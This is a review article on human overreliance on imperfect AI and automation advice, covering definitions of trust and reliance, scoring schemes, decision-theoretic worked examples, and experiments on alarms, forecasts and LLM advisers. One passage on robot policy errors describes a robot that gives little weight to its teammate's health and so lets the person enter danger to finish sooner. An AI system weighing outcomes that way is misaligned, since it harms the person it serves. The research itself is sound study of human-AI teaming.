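# Overreliance on imperfect AI recommendations in safety-critical decisions, and how well trust measures predict it

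## What trust, reliance, compliance and overreliance mean

Overreliance means following a system's advice when the available evidence called for a different choice. The problem first drew attention in aviation, where pilots work with automation that is nearly always right. It now also affects doctors, soldiers and others who consult an artificial intelligence (AI) system before making a decision that can hurt someone. Research on overreliance depends on a few everyday words, chiefly trust, reliance and compliance. Groups of researchers use these words differently, which explains some of the apparent conflict between their findings.

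*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) analysed simulated reconnaissance missions that help to separate the terms. A robot enters a building first, carrying a camera, a microphone and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and reports whether the building is safe. The person can follow its recommendation or ignore it. Protective gear would stop any threat inside, and entering a dangerous building without it means death, but the person also has reason to hurry. The robot's faulty camera cannot detect gunmen, so it declares buildings with gunmen in them safe. Its recommendations were right 80% of the time.

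### An attitude and a behaviour

Suppose the person leaves the gear off and walks in. That act is reliance, which means behaving in line with a system's output or leaving a task to it. Observers can see the act but not what the person thinks of the robot. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) uses the word trust only for that hidden attitude, which it defines as the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions hold at the door. If the person could see the room clearly or had nothing to lose, they would not need to trust the robot.

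Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. They explain this with a sequence from social psychology: beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect what the operator does. So a person may trust the robot and still put on the gear out of ordinary caution, or distrust it and go in without the gear because time is short.

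Examples of people relying on advice they do not trust are easy to find outside the laboratory. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that taking the advice is the best available option. Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of AI Reliance*, describe a judge who distrusts a program that predicts reoffending but still bases sentences on it, either for lack of an alternative or to pass on some of the responsibility. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also influences the decision.

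Some definitions draw the line between trust and reliance elsewhere. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 paper on trust between people defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Lee and See call this the most widely used definition. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses the same idea and reserves "reliance" for acting on the advice. This difference is acceptable as long as the definition of trust excludes behaviour. An older definition from aviation research, quoted by Eckhardt and colleagues, includes behaviour. It defines trust as both how far a pilot believes that the automation will do its job and how far the pilot behaves as if it will. Under that definition, a pilot who is too busy to do anything except leave the autopilot running appears to trust it.

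Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. A single overall level of trust may not be enough, though. The robot's chemical sensor works and its camera does not, so it makes sense to believe the robot about gas and doubt it about gunmen. Lee and See's term for trust that attaches to particular functions is functional specificity. A person who believes the robot is right about 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated on average, but could still be killed by a gunman the camera missed.

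### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people use automation supplied the standard names for the two ways of getting reliance wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglect or underuse of it, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. They use a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people who must work with the result. Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. When a system gives advice, disuse is usually called underreliance, which means rejecting a recommendation that the person should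 have followed.

Automation bias, which can lead to misuse, is a psychological tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or to miss what the system does not flag. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong recommendation without weighing other information, for instance by entering a building unprotected on the robot's recommendation despite hearing angry voices inside. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem because the system gave no sign of it, and the long drift of the *Royal Majesty* looks like an example. Following one wrong recommendation does not establish automation bias, because a person with no contrary evidence and no means of checking can do so without being biased.

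### Alarms, silence and "compliance"

The robot could instead sound an alarm when it detects danger and otherwise stay silent. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, pointed out that such a system requires two behaviours: responding when it warns, which he called compliance, and holding back when it is silent, which he called reliance. Both words also have broader meanings, so the terms alarm compliance and all-clear reliance are safer. A person can show a lot of one and little of the other. For example, someone may put on the gear at every alarm but also half the time when there is no alarm.

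Robot studies use "compliance" more broadly, to mean following any recommendation. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) measures it as the percentage of the robot's recommendations that a participant followed, which doesn't distinguish "wear the gear" from "you can leave it off". In one of the reconnaissance experiments, people complied more when the robot explained both its decisions and what it had learned from its mistakes, but Gurney and colleagues note that the increase seemed to come from the advice to leave the gear off. The nearest equivalent in Meyer's scheme is a rise in all-clear reliance, which is dangerous if the camera is broken.

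### Turning behaviour into scores

Most experiments on AI advice use a procedure from research on human advisers. The participant answers, sees the advice, and then answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. The first answer shows how the person would have answered without the advice.

In a hypothetical example, a person makes 100 decisions between gear and no gear, with advice from an AI system that is right in 80 of them. The person's first answer, given before seeing the advice, differs from it in 30 of the 80 cases where the system is right and in 15 of the 20 where it is wrong. After seeing the advice, the person switches to it in 21 of those 30 cases and 9 of those 15, and keeps every first answer that already matched it.

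| | First answer matched the advice | Disagreed, then switched | Disagreed, then kept own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right (80 cases) | 50 | 21 | 9 |
| System wrong (20 cases) | 5 | 9 | 6 |

The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which the person switched to the advised answer, 30 of 45, or 67%. Overreliance is the share of disagreements with wrong advice in which the person switched, 9 of 15, or 60%. Underreliance is the share of disagreements with right advice in which the person did not switch, 9 of 30, or 30%. Final agreement is the share of all cases in which the person's final answer matches the advice, or 85%.

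Schemmer and colleagues, whose scheme this follows, count correct responses to advice instead of mistakes. When person and system initially disagree, "relative AI reliance" is the share of right advice accepted, here 70%, and "relative self-reliance" is the share of wrong advice resisted, here 40%. They exclude cases in which the two agreed from the start, because it is impossible to tell whether the advice had any effect. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, participants accepted right advice in only 30% of the relevant disagreements and resisted wrong advice in 72%, so they deferred to the system far less than the person in the example. When the system highlighted the words behind its verdict, acceptance of right advice rose to 39% and resistance to wrong advice hardly changed.

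Final agreement would have been a poor guide to any of this. In the example, 55 of the 85 agreements come from cases in which the person already had the same answer as the system, so someone who never read the advice would have agreed in those too. The other 30 could have been any of the 45 cases in which the person first disagreed. If the person had switched in all 30 cases of right advice and none of the 15 cases of wrong advice, final agreement would still be 85%, with no overreliance and 95 correct decisions. If the person had switched in all 15 cases of wrong advice and only 15 of the others, final agreement would again be 85%, but with 100% overreliance and 65 correct decisions. The switch rate is 67% in both scenarios, so it doesn't distinguish them either. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that, in general, a given level of agreement is compatible with a range of decision quality. With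 a system that is 70% accurate and a person who follows 70% of its advice, anything from 40% to 100% of the final decisions can be correct.

An overall score of appropriate decisions can also mislead, because it combines responses to right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%).

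Studies that report a rate of overreliance need to state its denominator. Some studies count every case in which the person ends up agreeing with wrong advice, including the five in which both the person and the AI were wrong from the start. That gives 14 of 20, or 70%. A formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides the nine harmful switches by all 45 disagreements, which gives 20%. Because the same behaviour can produce either figure, comparing percentages across papers without checking how each was calculated is close to meaningless.

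A deeper objection to all these counts is that they score a choice by its outcome. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own answer, which is 67% in the example. It then compares the person's decisions with those a rational decision-maker would have made with the same information. Suppose nothing in the 45 disagreements hinted at which recommendations were wrong, and all mistakes were equally serious (at the door they plainly are not). The system is right in 30 of those 45 cases, so the best policy is to switch every time. That yields 80 correct decisions, against 65 for the person's first answers and 77 for their final ones, so by this standard the person relied too little, despite an "overreliance" score of 60%.

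If clues such as those voices behind the door had separated good advice from bad, the ideal person would also have switched 30 times, always in the right cases, and finished with 95 correct decisions. The real person switched just as often but lost 18 decisions by choosing the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss and separate it from the loss caused by following advice too often or too seldom. Their approach is sounder in principle, and it fits the definition of overreliance in terms of available evidence. But it requires the experimenter to know what evidence each participant had, which is probably why most studies still count the wrong recommendations that participants followed.

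### Why reliance cannot stand in for trust

Many papers also treat these behavioural scores as measures of trust. Schoeffer and colleagues object to the phrase "behavioral trust measure" for this reason. Benk and Sokol (2026) observe in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, though the two ideas are distinct.

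Using a person's 67% switch rate as the measure of their trust is circular, because trust then predicts switching by definition. The person may have switched because they doubted their own answers or wanted to finish sooner. Gurney and colleagues come near this problem when they compare a questionnaire on people's general disposition to trust with the choices people make early in a mission. The early choices predicted later compliance better than the questionnaire did. Gurney and colleagues assume, in line with theory, that trust and compliance go together, and so suggest that the choices may also reflect a person's "true predisposition to trust" more accurately. They state this assumption openly, but it is what is in dispute. Caution or habit carried over from one building to the next would produce the same pattern.

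Researchers can test whether trust predicts reliance only if they measure the two separately, which they can't do if they define trust as following advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares people's answers on a scale of trust and intention with their actual use of an AI system's advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far people followed the advice.

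## When following imperfect advice is the right choice

Following a system that is sometimes wrong can still be the best choice, depending on how likely danger is, given the advice, and how harmful each kind of mistake would be. In the reconnaissance task, the robot's sensors take a noisy reading, its software turns the reading into a probability of danger, and a rule turns that probability into a recommendation. The person then decides whether to wear the gear.

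### How the robot arrives at its advice

In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), the robot's software uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true state of the world is hidden. "Partially observable" means that the software has only imperfect readings to work with. For example, a chemical sensor usually detects a weapon, but it can miss one or register one that isn't there. From the readings and stored error rates for each sensor, the software calculates a probability for each possible state, such as a 33% chance of toxic chemicals in the farm supply store. These probabilities make up its "belief". "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken, which keeps the calculation manageable.

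For each possible recommendation, the software then estimates the effects on the person's health and on the time the mission takes. It scores these effects with a reward function, which adds points for a completed search and a healthy teammate and subtracts points for lost time, and issues the recommendation with the highest expected score. Wang and colleagues' robot finds the best action for its current belief by simulating a limited number of steps ahead, rather than working out in advance a whole policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every possible belief. Gurney and colleagues also analysed an experiment in which the robot had learned its policy from lost time and deaths through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

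The faulty camera causes a sensor error, in which the software reasons correctly from a bad reading. A better camera would reduce sensor errors but would not fix a policy error, in which the reading and the probability can both be right but the rule weighs the outcomes badly. Wang and colleagues note that a robot that gives little weight to its teammate's health may let the person enter dangerous places to finish the search sooner. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) simulates this kind of mismatch between a robot's weights and a person's in a similar search, where an armoured robot provides protection but takes time to deploy. Software can also overestimate the accuracy of its sensors, which makes the probability wrong even when the sensors work as designed.

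### A worked example

Suppose danger is present in 20% of buildings. The sensor catches 90% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe buildings, and the robot simply passes on the result. Over 1,000 buildings, the reports would come out like this:

| Report | Dangerous buildings | Safe buildings | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Danger" | 180 | 80 | 180 of 260, or 69% |
| "Safe" | 20 | 720 | 20 of 740, or 2.7% |

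This is Bayes' theorem in the form of a count. It combines how common danger is with how often the sensor errs.

Suppose wearing the gear takes 10 extra seconds and stops any threat. Without it, the average delay is the chance of danger multiplied by the delay an accident would cause. Wearing the gear saves time on average when the chance of danger exceeds 10 seconds divided by the delay from an accident. If an accident causes a 300-second delay, the threshold is 3.3%. The risk after "safe" is 2.7%, so the person should follow the advice and leave the gear off. If an accident causes a 600-second delay, the threshold falls to 1.7% and the person should wear the gear despite the advice. Going in unprotected after the same "safe" reading is therefore sensible in the first case and overreliance in the second.

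| Average time lost per building | Accident costs 300 seconds | Accident costs 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice | 8.6 seconds | 14.6 seconds |
| Always wear the gear | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Never wear the gear | 60 seconds | 120 seconds |

If an accident would waste more than 370 seconds, someone with no other evidence should wear the gear whatever the sensor reports, so a sensor that is right 90% of the time is useless to them. The time lost to an accident can change during a mission. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a death sent the team back to search the whole town again, which wastes more time after seven buildings than after one. A "safe" report could therefore be worth following early in the mission but not later.

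The right choice also depends on how common danger is. If only 2% of buildings were dangerous, 84% of the same sensor's warnings would be false. But the chance of danger after a warning would still be about 16%, well above either threshold, so the person should follow it.

A single reliability figure doesn't show these differences. The robot with the faulty camera was 80% reliable overall, but all its mistakes were "safe" reports, so at least 20% of those reports were wrong. Someone who knew this and had no other information should have worn the gear despite a "safe" report whenever the penalty for an accident was more than five times the penalty for wearing the gear. Gurney and colleagues call the time penalty for dying prohibitive, so this robot's "safe" reports were probably not worth following.

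The example can also show how a policy error arises. Suppose the robot's rule treats an accident as a loss of 300 seconds, when this person would really lose 600. After a "safe" reading, the robot will recommend no gear, which is wrong for this person even though the 2.7% probability is correct. A person who knows the probability can apply their own threshold instead. Some of Gurney and colleagues' robots stated their confidence, with messages such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment". If the assessment is "safe", that leaves a 22% chance of danger. Wearing the gear is then worth 10 seconds whenever an accident would lose the person more than about 45, so the message is a good reason to wear it even though it sounds reassuring.

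### Adding the person's own evidence

People at the door usually have some evidence of their own, and signal detection theory describes how they should use it. Dangerous buildings tend to produce stronger signs of danger than safe ones, but the two ranges overlap. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the person's sensitivity, written d′. The person uses the gear when the signs pass some cutoff. With a lower cutoff, they miss fewer dangers but use the gear needlessly more often.

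Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, express the best cutoff as a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the signs are in a dangerous building than in a safe one:

best cutoff = (chance of safety ÷ chance of danger) × (cost of a needless precaution ÷ extra cost of a missed danger)

The advice changes the first bracket, the odds against danger. If an accident takes 300 seconds, a needless precaution wastes 10 seconds and a missed danger loses 290 more than wearing the gear would have. After "safe", the odds are 36 to 1 against danger and the cutoff is 1.24, so the person should wear the gear if what they notice is at least 1.24 times as likely in a dangerous building as in a safe one. After "danger", the cutoff is about 1/65, so they should leave the gear off only if what they notice is at least 65 times as likely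 in a safe building. The first cutoff is 81 times the second, and that ratio depends only on the sensor's accuracy. Doubling the time lost to an accident roughly halves both cutoffs, so the ratio stays at 81.

Suppose the person hears angry voices, which are three times as likely in a dangerous building. After the robot reports "safe", the voices raise the chance of danger from 2.7% to 7.7%, so the person should put on the gear. This assumes the voices are new information, but the robot has a microphone, so its report may already take them into account. If so, the person is counting them twice. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model people who make this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. When the overlap is large, a more capable AI can make such a person less accurate, because it supplies more evidence to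 double-count. Giving the AI less weight than it deserves can partly compensate, so in this model perfectly calibrated trust does not always produce the best decisions.

Combining a person's judgment with an aid's advice may add little accuracy, even when done ideally. Meyer and Kuchar's calculations imply that if danger and safety are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a person and an aid who are each right about 69% of the time can reach about 74% together. If the aid alone is right 84% of the time, adding that person raises accuracy to only about 85%. These combined figures are upper limits, since they assume that the person and the aid have independent information and that the person weighs the advice perfectly.

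### Following only some of the advice

Following a fallible system most of the time can be less accurate than always following it, though it may seem like a reasonable compromise. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, the person can't tell good advice from bad, and rejecting right advice is as harmful as accepting wrong advice. Always following the system gives 80% accuracy. Probability matching means following it 80% of the time, to match its reliability. If the person picks the cases at random, they accept right advice in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and reject wrong advice in 4% (0.2 × 0.2), for a total accuracy of 68%. Accuracy falls because four out of five rejections replace a right answer with a wrong one.

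Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) make a similar point about harder problems in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, a paper from the late 1980s later republished online. A person who is right 60% of the time without help receives advice that is right 70% of the time and accepts half of it at random. When they reject it, they have less time left to solve the problem and are right only 40% of the time. Their overall accuracy falls to 55%, lower than without the advice.

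The result improves if the person can spot bad advice, but choosing which advice to follow beats following all of it only when the person chooses well enough. If they accept 70% of right advice and only 30% of wrong advice, they are right 66% of the time, which beats working alone but doesn't beat following every recommendation. In another of Lehner and colleagues' examples, the aid is right only 55% of the time, but the user accepts 90% of its right advice and 10% of its wrong advice. The user is then right 68% of the time, better than either the user or the aid alone.

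Raees and Papangelis argue that a person who follows every decision of an accurate system is merely complying, not relying on it appropriately. That criticism is fair only if the person could have checked the advice but did not.

### Teams that score below their aid

In experiments, people with an aid usually do better than people without one, but often worse than the aid would have done alone. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked 113 people in three experiments to judge whether images contained more orange or blue dots. They told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time. Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, so they would have done better by always following it. Awarding points for correct answers did not clearly improve their accuracy, and neither did showing them a rating of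 how strong the aid's evidence was.

The participants' sensitivity came closest to what probability matching predicts, but the pattern of their answers did not fit random deferral at the rate it implies. Bartlett and McCarley tentatively favour the explanation that people moved their cutoff in the right direction after each piece of advice, but only about half as far as they should have. Meyer and Kuchar also found in earlier studies that people gave good aids too little weight, and that they gave worthless ones too much. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which people had most to gain from the advice.

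The pattern also appears in security tasks. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which people compared faces with help from a simulated recognition system. They became more accurate, but they overturned correct decisions and let errors stand, and never became as accurate as the system alone. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people looking for hostile ships also did better with an aid, but not as well as the aid itself. When the researchers withdrew the aid, participants showed little sign of having learned the task, which suggests that most of the improvement came from following the aid.

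*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that human-AI teams outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, using an almost entirely different set of studies. It found that teams outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but did 0.35 worse than the better of the two, though only 171 of its 1,955 results could be used for the comparison with the better of the two. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses.

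The outcome depends partly on whether the human or the AI is better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, teams performed 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone when the AI was better, but outperformed both the human and the AI alone when the human was better. One experiment gave people an AI that was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI, the skill that Lehner's arithmetic requires.

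People lose some accuracy by giving good advice too little weight. Kong and colleagues analysed 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone would have done better than the people using it. In a simulation, giving GPT-4o's information the right weight recovered about 2.6 points, while the same correction gained almost nothing with the weaker model.

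However, people who are less accurate than the aid have not always relied on it badly, because accuracy counts a missed danger and a needless precaution as equal mistakes. When an accident means losing 600 seconds, someone who ignores the sensor and always wears the gear loses 10 seconds per building, compared with an average of 14.6 for someone who follows the sensor. Yet in hindsight, always wearing the gear is the right choice in only 20% of buildings, while the sensor is right in 90%.

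## How people respond to false alarms, misses and repeated errors

People who repeatedly use a fallible system see some of its mistakes and can adjust to them. The right adjustment depends on whether the mistakes are false alarms or misses, which are failures to warn of a real danger. If half the alarms are false but the system never misses a danger, people should check each alarm and do other work in between. If every alarm is real but the system often misses dangers, they should act on alarms immediately and keep watch the rest of the time. False alarms should therefore lower only alarm compliance, and misses should lower only all-clear reliance.

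### Whether the two kinds of error have separate effects

Joachim Meyer first suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). In that experiment, students did a task similar to controlling a production process, with a warning indicator to help them. They partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but were still responding to worthless ones at the end of the experiment. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer developed the idea into a general analysis of how people should and do respond to alarms.

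Dixon and Wickens (2006), at the University of Illinois, tested the separation between compliance with alarms and all-clear reliance. Pilots flew a simulated drone between waypoints, searched for targets and watched four gauges, while an aid sounded whenever it detected a fault. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, report that misses in that experiment affected only all-clear reliance, whereas false alarms seemed to reduce both behaviours. The evidence that false alarms reduced all-clear reliance was weak, because performance on the pilots' other tasks was not a sensitive measure of it and pilots in these early studies typically met only two or three errors of the kind the aid mainly made.

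*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) used eye movements to study how 39 student pilots responded to alerts during a simulated drone flight with ten gauge faults. One aid gave three false alarms and missed one fault, while another gave one false alarm and missed three faults. When pilots were busy, they took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert from the aid prone to false alarms, but only 4 seconds with the aid prone to misses. Busy pilots detected 42% of faults with the first aid and 58% with the second. Pilots with no aid detected 92%, so both aids made detection worse.

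False alarms also changed what pilots did when the aid was silent. These pilots spent 11% of their time looking at the gauges, about twice as much as pilots with a perfect aid. Some of that checking was reasonable, because their aid missed one fault.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley's own experiment, published in a journal in 2007, removed the ambiguity by giving each imperfect aid only one kind of error. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge made deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key if its value left the safe range. Half of the 80 trials contained a fault, and after each trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had responded correctly. Of the four groups of eight students, one had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right in 60% of trials. The researchers told students whether their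 aid would make mistakes and what kind.

| Aid | Alarms that were right | Silences that were right | Time to report a fault after a true alarm | Aid's errors that students went along with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.41 seconds | none to follow |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.69 seconds | 35% |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.37 seconds | 5% |

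Misses had the effect that Meyer's distinction predicts. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms as quickly as those with the perfect aid, and they watched the gauge themselves and caught nearly all the faults it missed. False alarms did not fit the prediction. They slowed responses to true alarms about fourfold, to well above the 0.91 seconds that students with no aid took. They also made students worse at following the ball before any alarm had sounded, which suggests that students were watching the gauge even though this aid never missed a fault. The test statistics that Dixon and colleagues report imply that this aid's group differed from the perfect aid's group by about 1.8 standard deviations in response time and 1.9 in tracking. These effects are very large, but their exact size is uncertain because each group had only eight people.

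The separation between the two behaviours failed in how students divided their attention, but hardly at all in their answers. When the aid was correctly silent, students agreed with it 92% of the time if it was prone to false alarms and 93% of the time if it was perfect. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid accepted its silence but apparently looked at the gauge first. Recording only final answers would have made the two behaviours look separate.

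Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms make people distrust the system even when it is silent because they are noticeable and annoying, so people come to regard the whole system as bad. Another possibility is that frequent alarms disrupt the tracking task. Students may also have checked the gauge in advance so that they could judge the next alarm quickly, which would be sensible when almost half the alarms are false. Dixon and colleagues doubt this last explanation because the students took longer to respond. But students could have prepared and still responded slowly because the gauge was confusing. The experiment shows that false alarms can have wider effects than misses, but not how much of the extra checking was irrational.

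The students also followed about a third of the false alarms, even though they distrusted the alarms, knew that the aid gave false ones, and could read the gauge themselves. In a dangerous job, the slow response to true alarms is probably the greater worry, because a warning can be worth acting on even when most warnings are false, as in the earlier sensor example.

### Forecasts that are right 70% or 90% of the time

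The alarm experiments compared two kinds of error at the same overall reliability, whereas Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, varied the reliability and mixed the two kinds of error. In experiments with 208 and 163 students (202 and 161 in the analysis), participants advised a hypothetical school whether to close because of snow, which it should do if at least six inches fell. In each of 20 trials, they saw a forecast, made a decision and then learned how much snow had fallen. The forecasts pointed to the right decision 70% of the time for half the participants and 90% of the time for the other half.

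Participants followed the 90% reliable forecasts about 90% of the time. They followed the 70% reliable ones about 85% of the time in the first experiment and 82% in the second, so tripling the error rate had only a small effect on behaviour. Participants had noticed the errors, however. Those given the 70% reliable forecasts later estimated that 32% had been wrong, on average, in both experiments, close to the true 30%. Those given the 90% reliable forecasts estimated 16% and 18%, well above the true 10%.

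Short considers an 85% rate of following too high for a system that is right 70% of the time. That assumes people should match probabilities, following a system only as often as it is right, although doing so makes them less accurate. All the errors came when the forecast was close to six inches, so participants had some reason to doubt those forecasts, and they departed from them more often. But even at 70% reliability, four of the seven close forecasts in each set of ten were right, so without a better clue, the best policy was to follow every forecast. Participants did not overrely on the poorer system in the sense that matters here, and with the better one they made fewer correct decisions than the forecasts alone would have produced.

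In some trials participants also saw temperature, humidity, pressure and wind data. In the first experiment the data always agreed with the forecast, even when it was wrong. In the second, the errors came from a faulty algorithm and the data pointed to the true outcome, so a careful reader could have caught them. Participants in the second experiment followed the forecasts less when they had the data, but their accuracy did not clearly improve, perhaps because many found the data confusing.

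### Advisers with good and bad records

In both the alarm and the forecast experiments, people learned after every trial whether the system had been right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared people who received this feedback with people who did not. The advice in their study came from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the models argued for it in conversation.

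Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The first four conversations established the adviser's record. The adviser agreed with the participant's first answer in two of them and disagreed in the other two. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's first answer, so the percentage persuaded is a switch rate.

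The meaning of the final-trial figures depends on which question Jones and colleagues chose. In Experiments 1 and 2, they chose one the participant was very unsure about, and the adviser was right about half the time. In Experiment 3, they chose the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser was always wrong. In Experiment 4, they chose questions that participants had answered confidently, half of them incorrectly.

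| Final trial | Feedback? | Adviser right in all four earlier trials | Right in two | Wrong in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, conversations (106 people) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3, conversations (97 people) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Experiment 4, LLM adviser (140 people) | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
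| Experiment 4, human adviser (123 people) | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 48% and 38% in Experiment 3 favours the bad adviser, but it is small enough to be due to chance. With feedback, the adviser's record mattered a great deal. Experiment 3 is the best evidence for this because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not.

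In Experiment 3, the adviser whose record had been perfect was wrong on the final question, so the 67% who followed it gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. The feedback that protected people from the bad adviser also left them exposed to a rare error by the good one. This is severe overreliance by the usual count, but deferring was not foolish, because these participants had just seen the adviser proved right four times, twice on questions where they themselves had been confident and wrong. Anyone who learns from a good record will be vulnerable in the same way when a normally reliable system fails.

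Some participants in Experiment 3 received a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer instead of having a conversation. These hints persuaded 17% of people, compared with 42% overall. When participants received feedback, an earlier record of being right also raised the figure for hints, from 6% to 25%. People seem to have learned how far the source was worth following, and there was no clear sign that conversing with it strengthened the effect of its record.

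Participants who received no feedback could still partly tell good arguments from bad ones. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the LLM disagreed with them, it won them over 81% of the time when it was right but only 48% of the time when it was wrong. They rejected many false claims, yet trusted the LLM just as much on the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the LLM was unreliable. Without feedback, participants could not confirm whether they or the LLM had been mistaken.

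#### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, some people received advice from GPT-5 and the rest from other participants recruited online. All the decision-makers received feedback. Over all five trials, their final answers matched the LLM's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser defended the answer the person already had, so they measure final agreement. When adviser and participant disagreed in the first conversation, the LLM persuaded 83% of participants and the human advisers persuaded 50%.

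A perfect record raised the LLM's success in the final trial from 55% to 90%, but made no significant difference for human advisers. One likely reason is that the humans could not explain the right answer well even when they had to argue for it. When defending a true position, they supported it with false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the LLM. About half the time, they were arguing against their own first answer. The human advisers were strangers who knew no more than the participants, so a human expert might have fared quite differently.

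Because people followed the LLM so readily from the start, Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs begins high and is "lost rather than gained". They have good evidence that trust begins high, but their evidence that it is then lost rather than gained is weaker, because the adviser was right less often in the final trials (half the time) than in the first trials they planned to compare them with. In a like-for-like comparison, a perfect record raised the LLM's success from 74% to 90%, although another version of the analysis left the increase uncertain.

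#### Ratings and behaviour

After the last conversation, participants rated their adviser. In Experiment 1, they rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong LLM's advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just followed it. In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, participants recognised that the adviser with the perfect record had been wrong less often than the others, but they were no more likely to follow it. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that people notice things about an adviser without acting on them.

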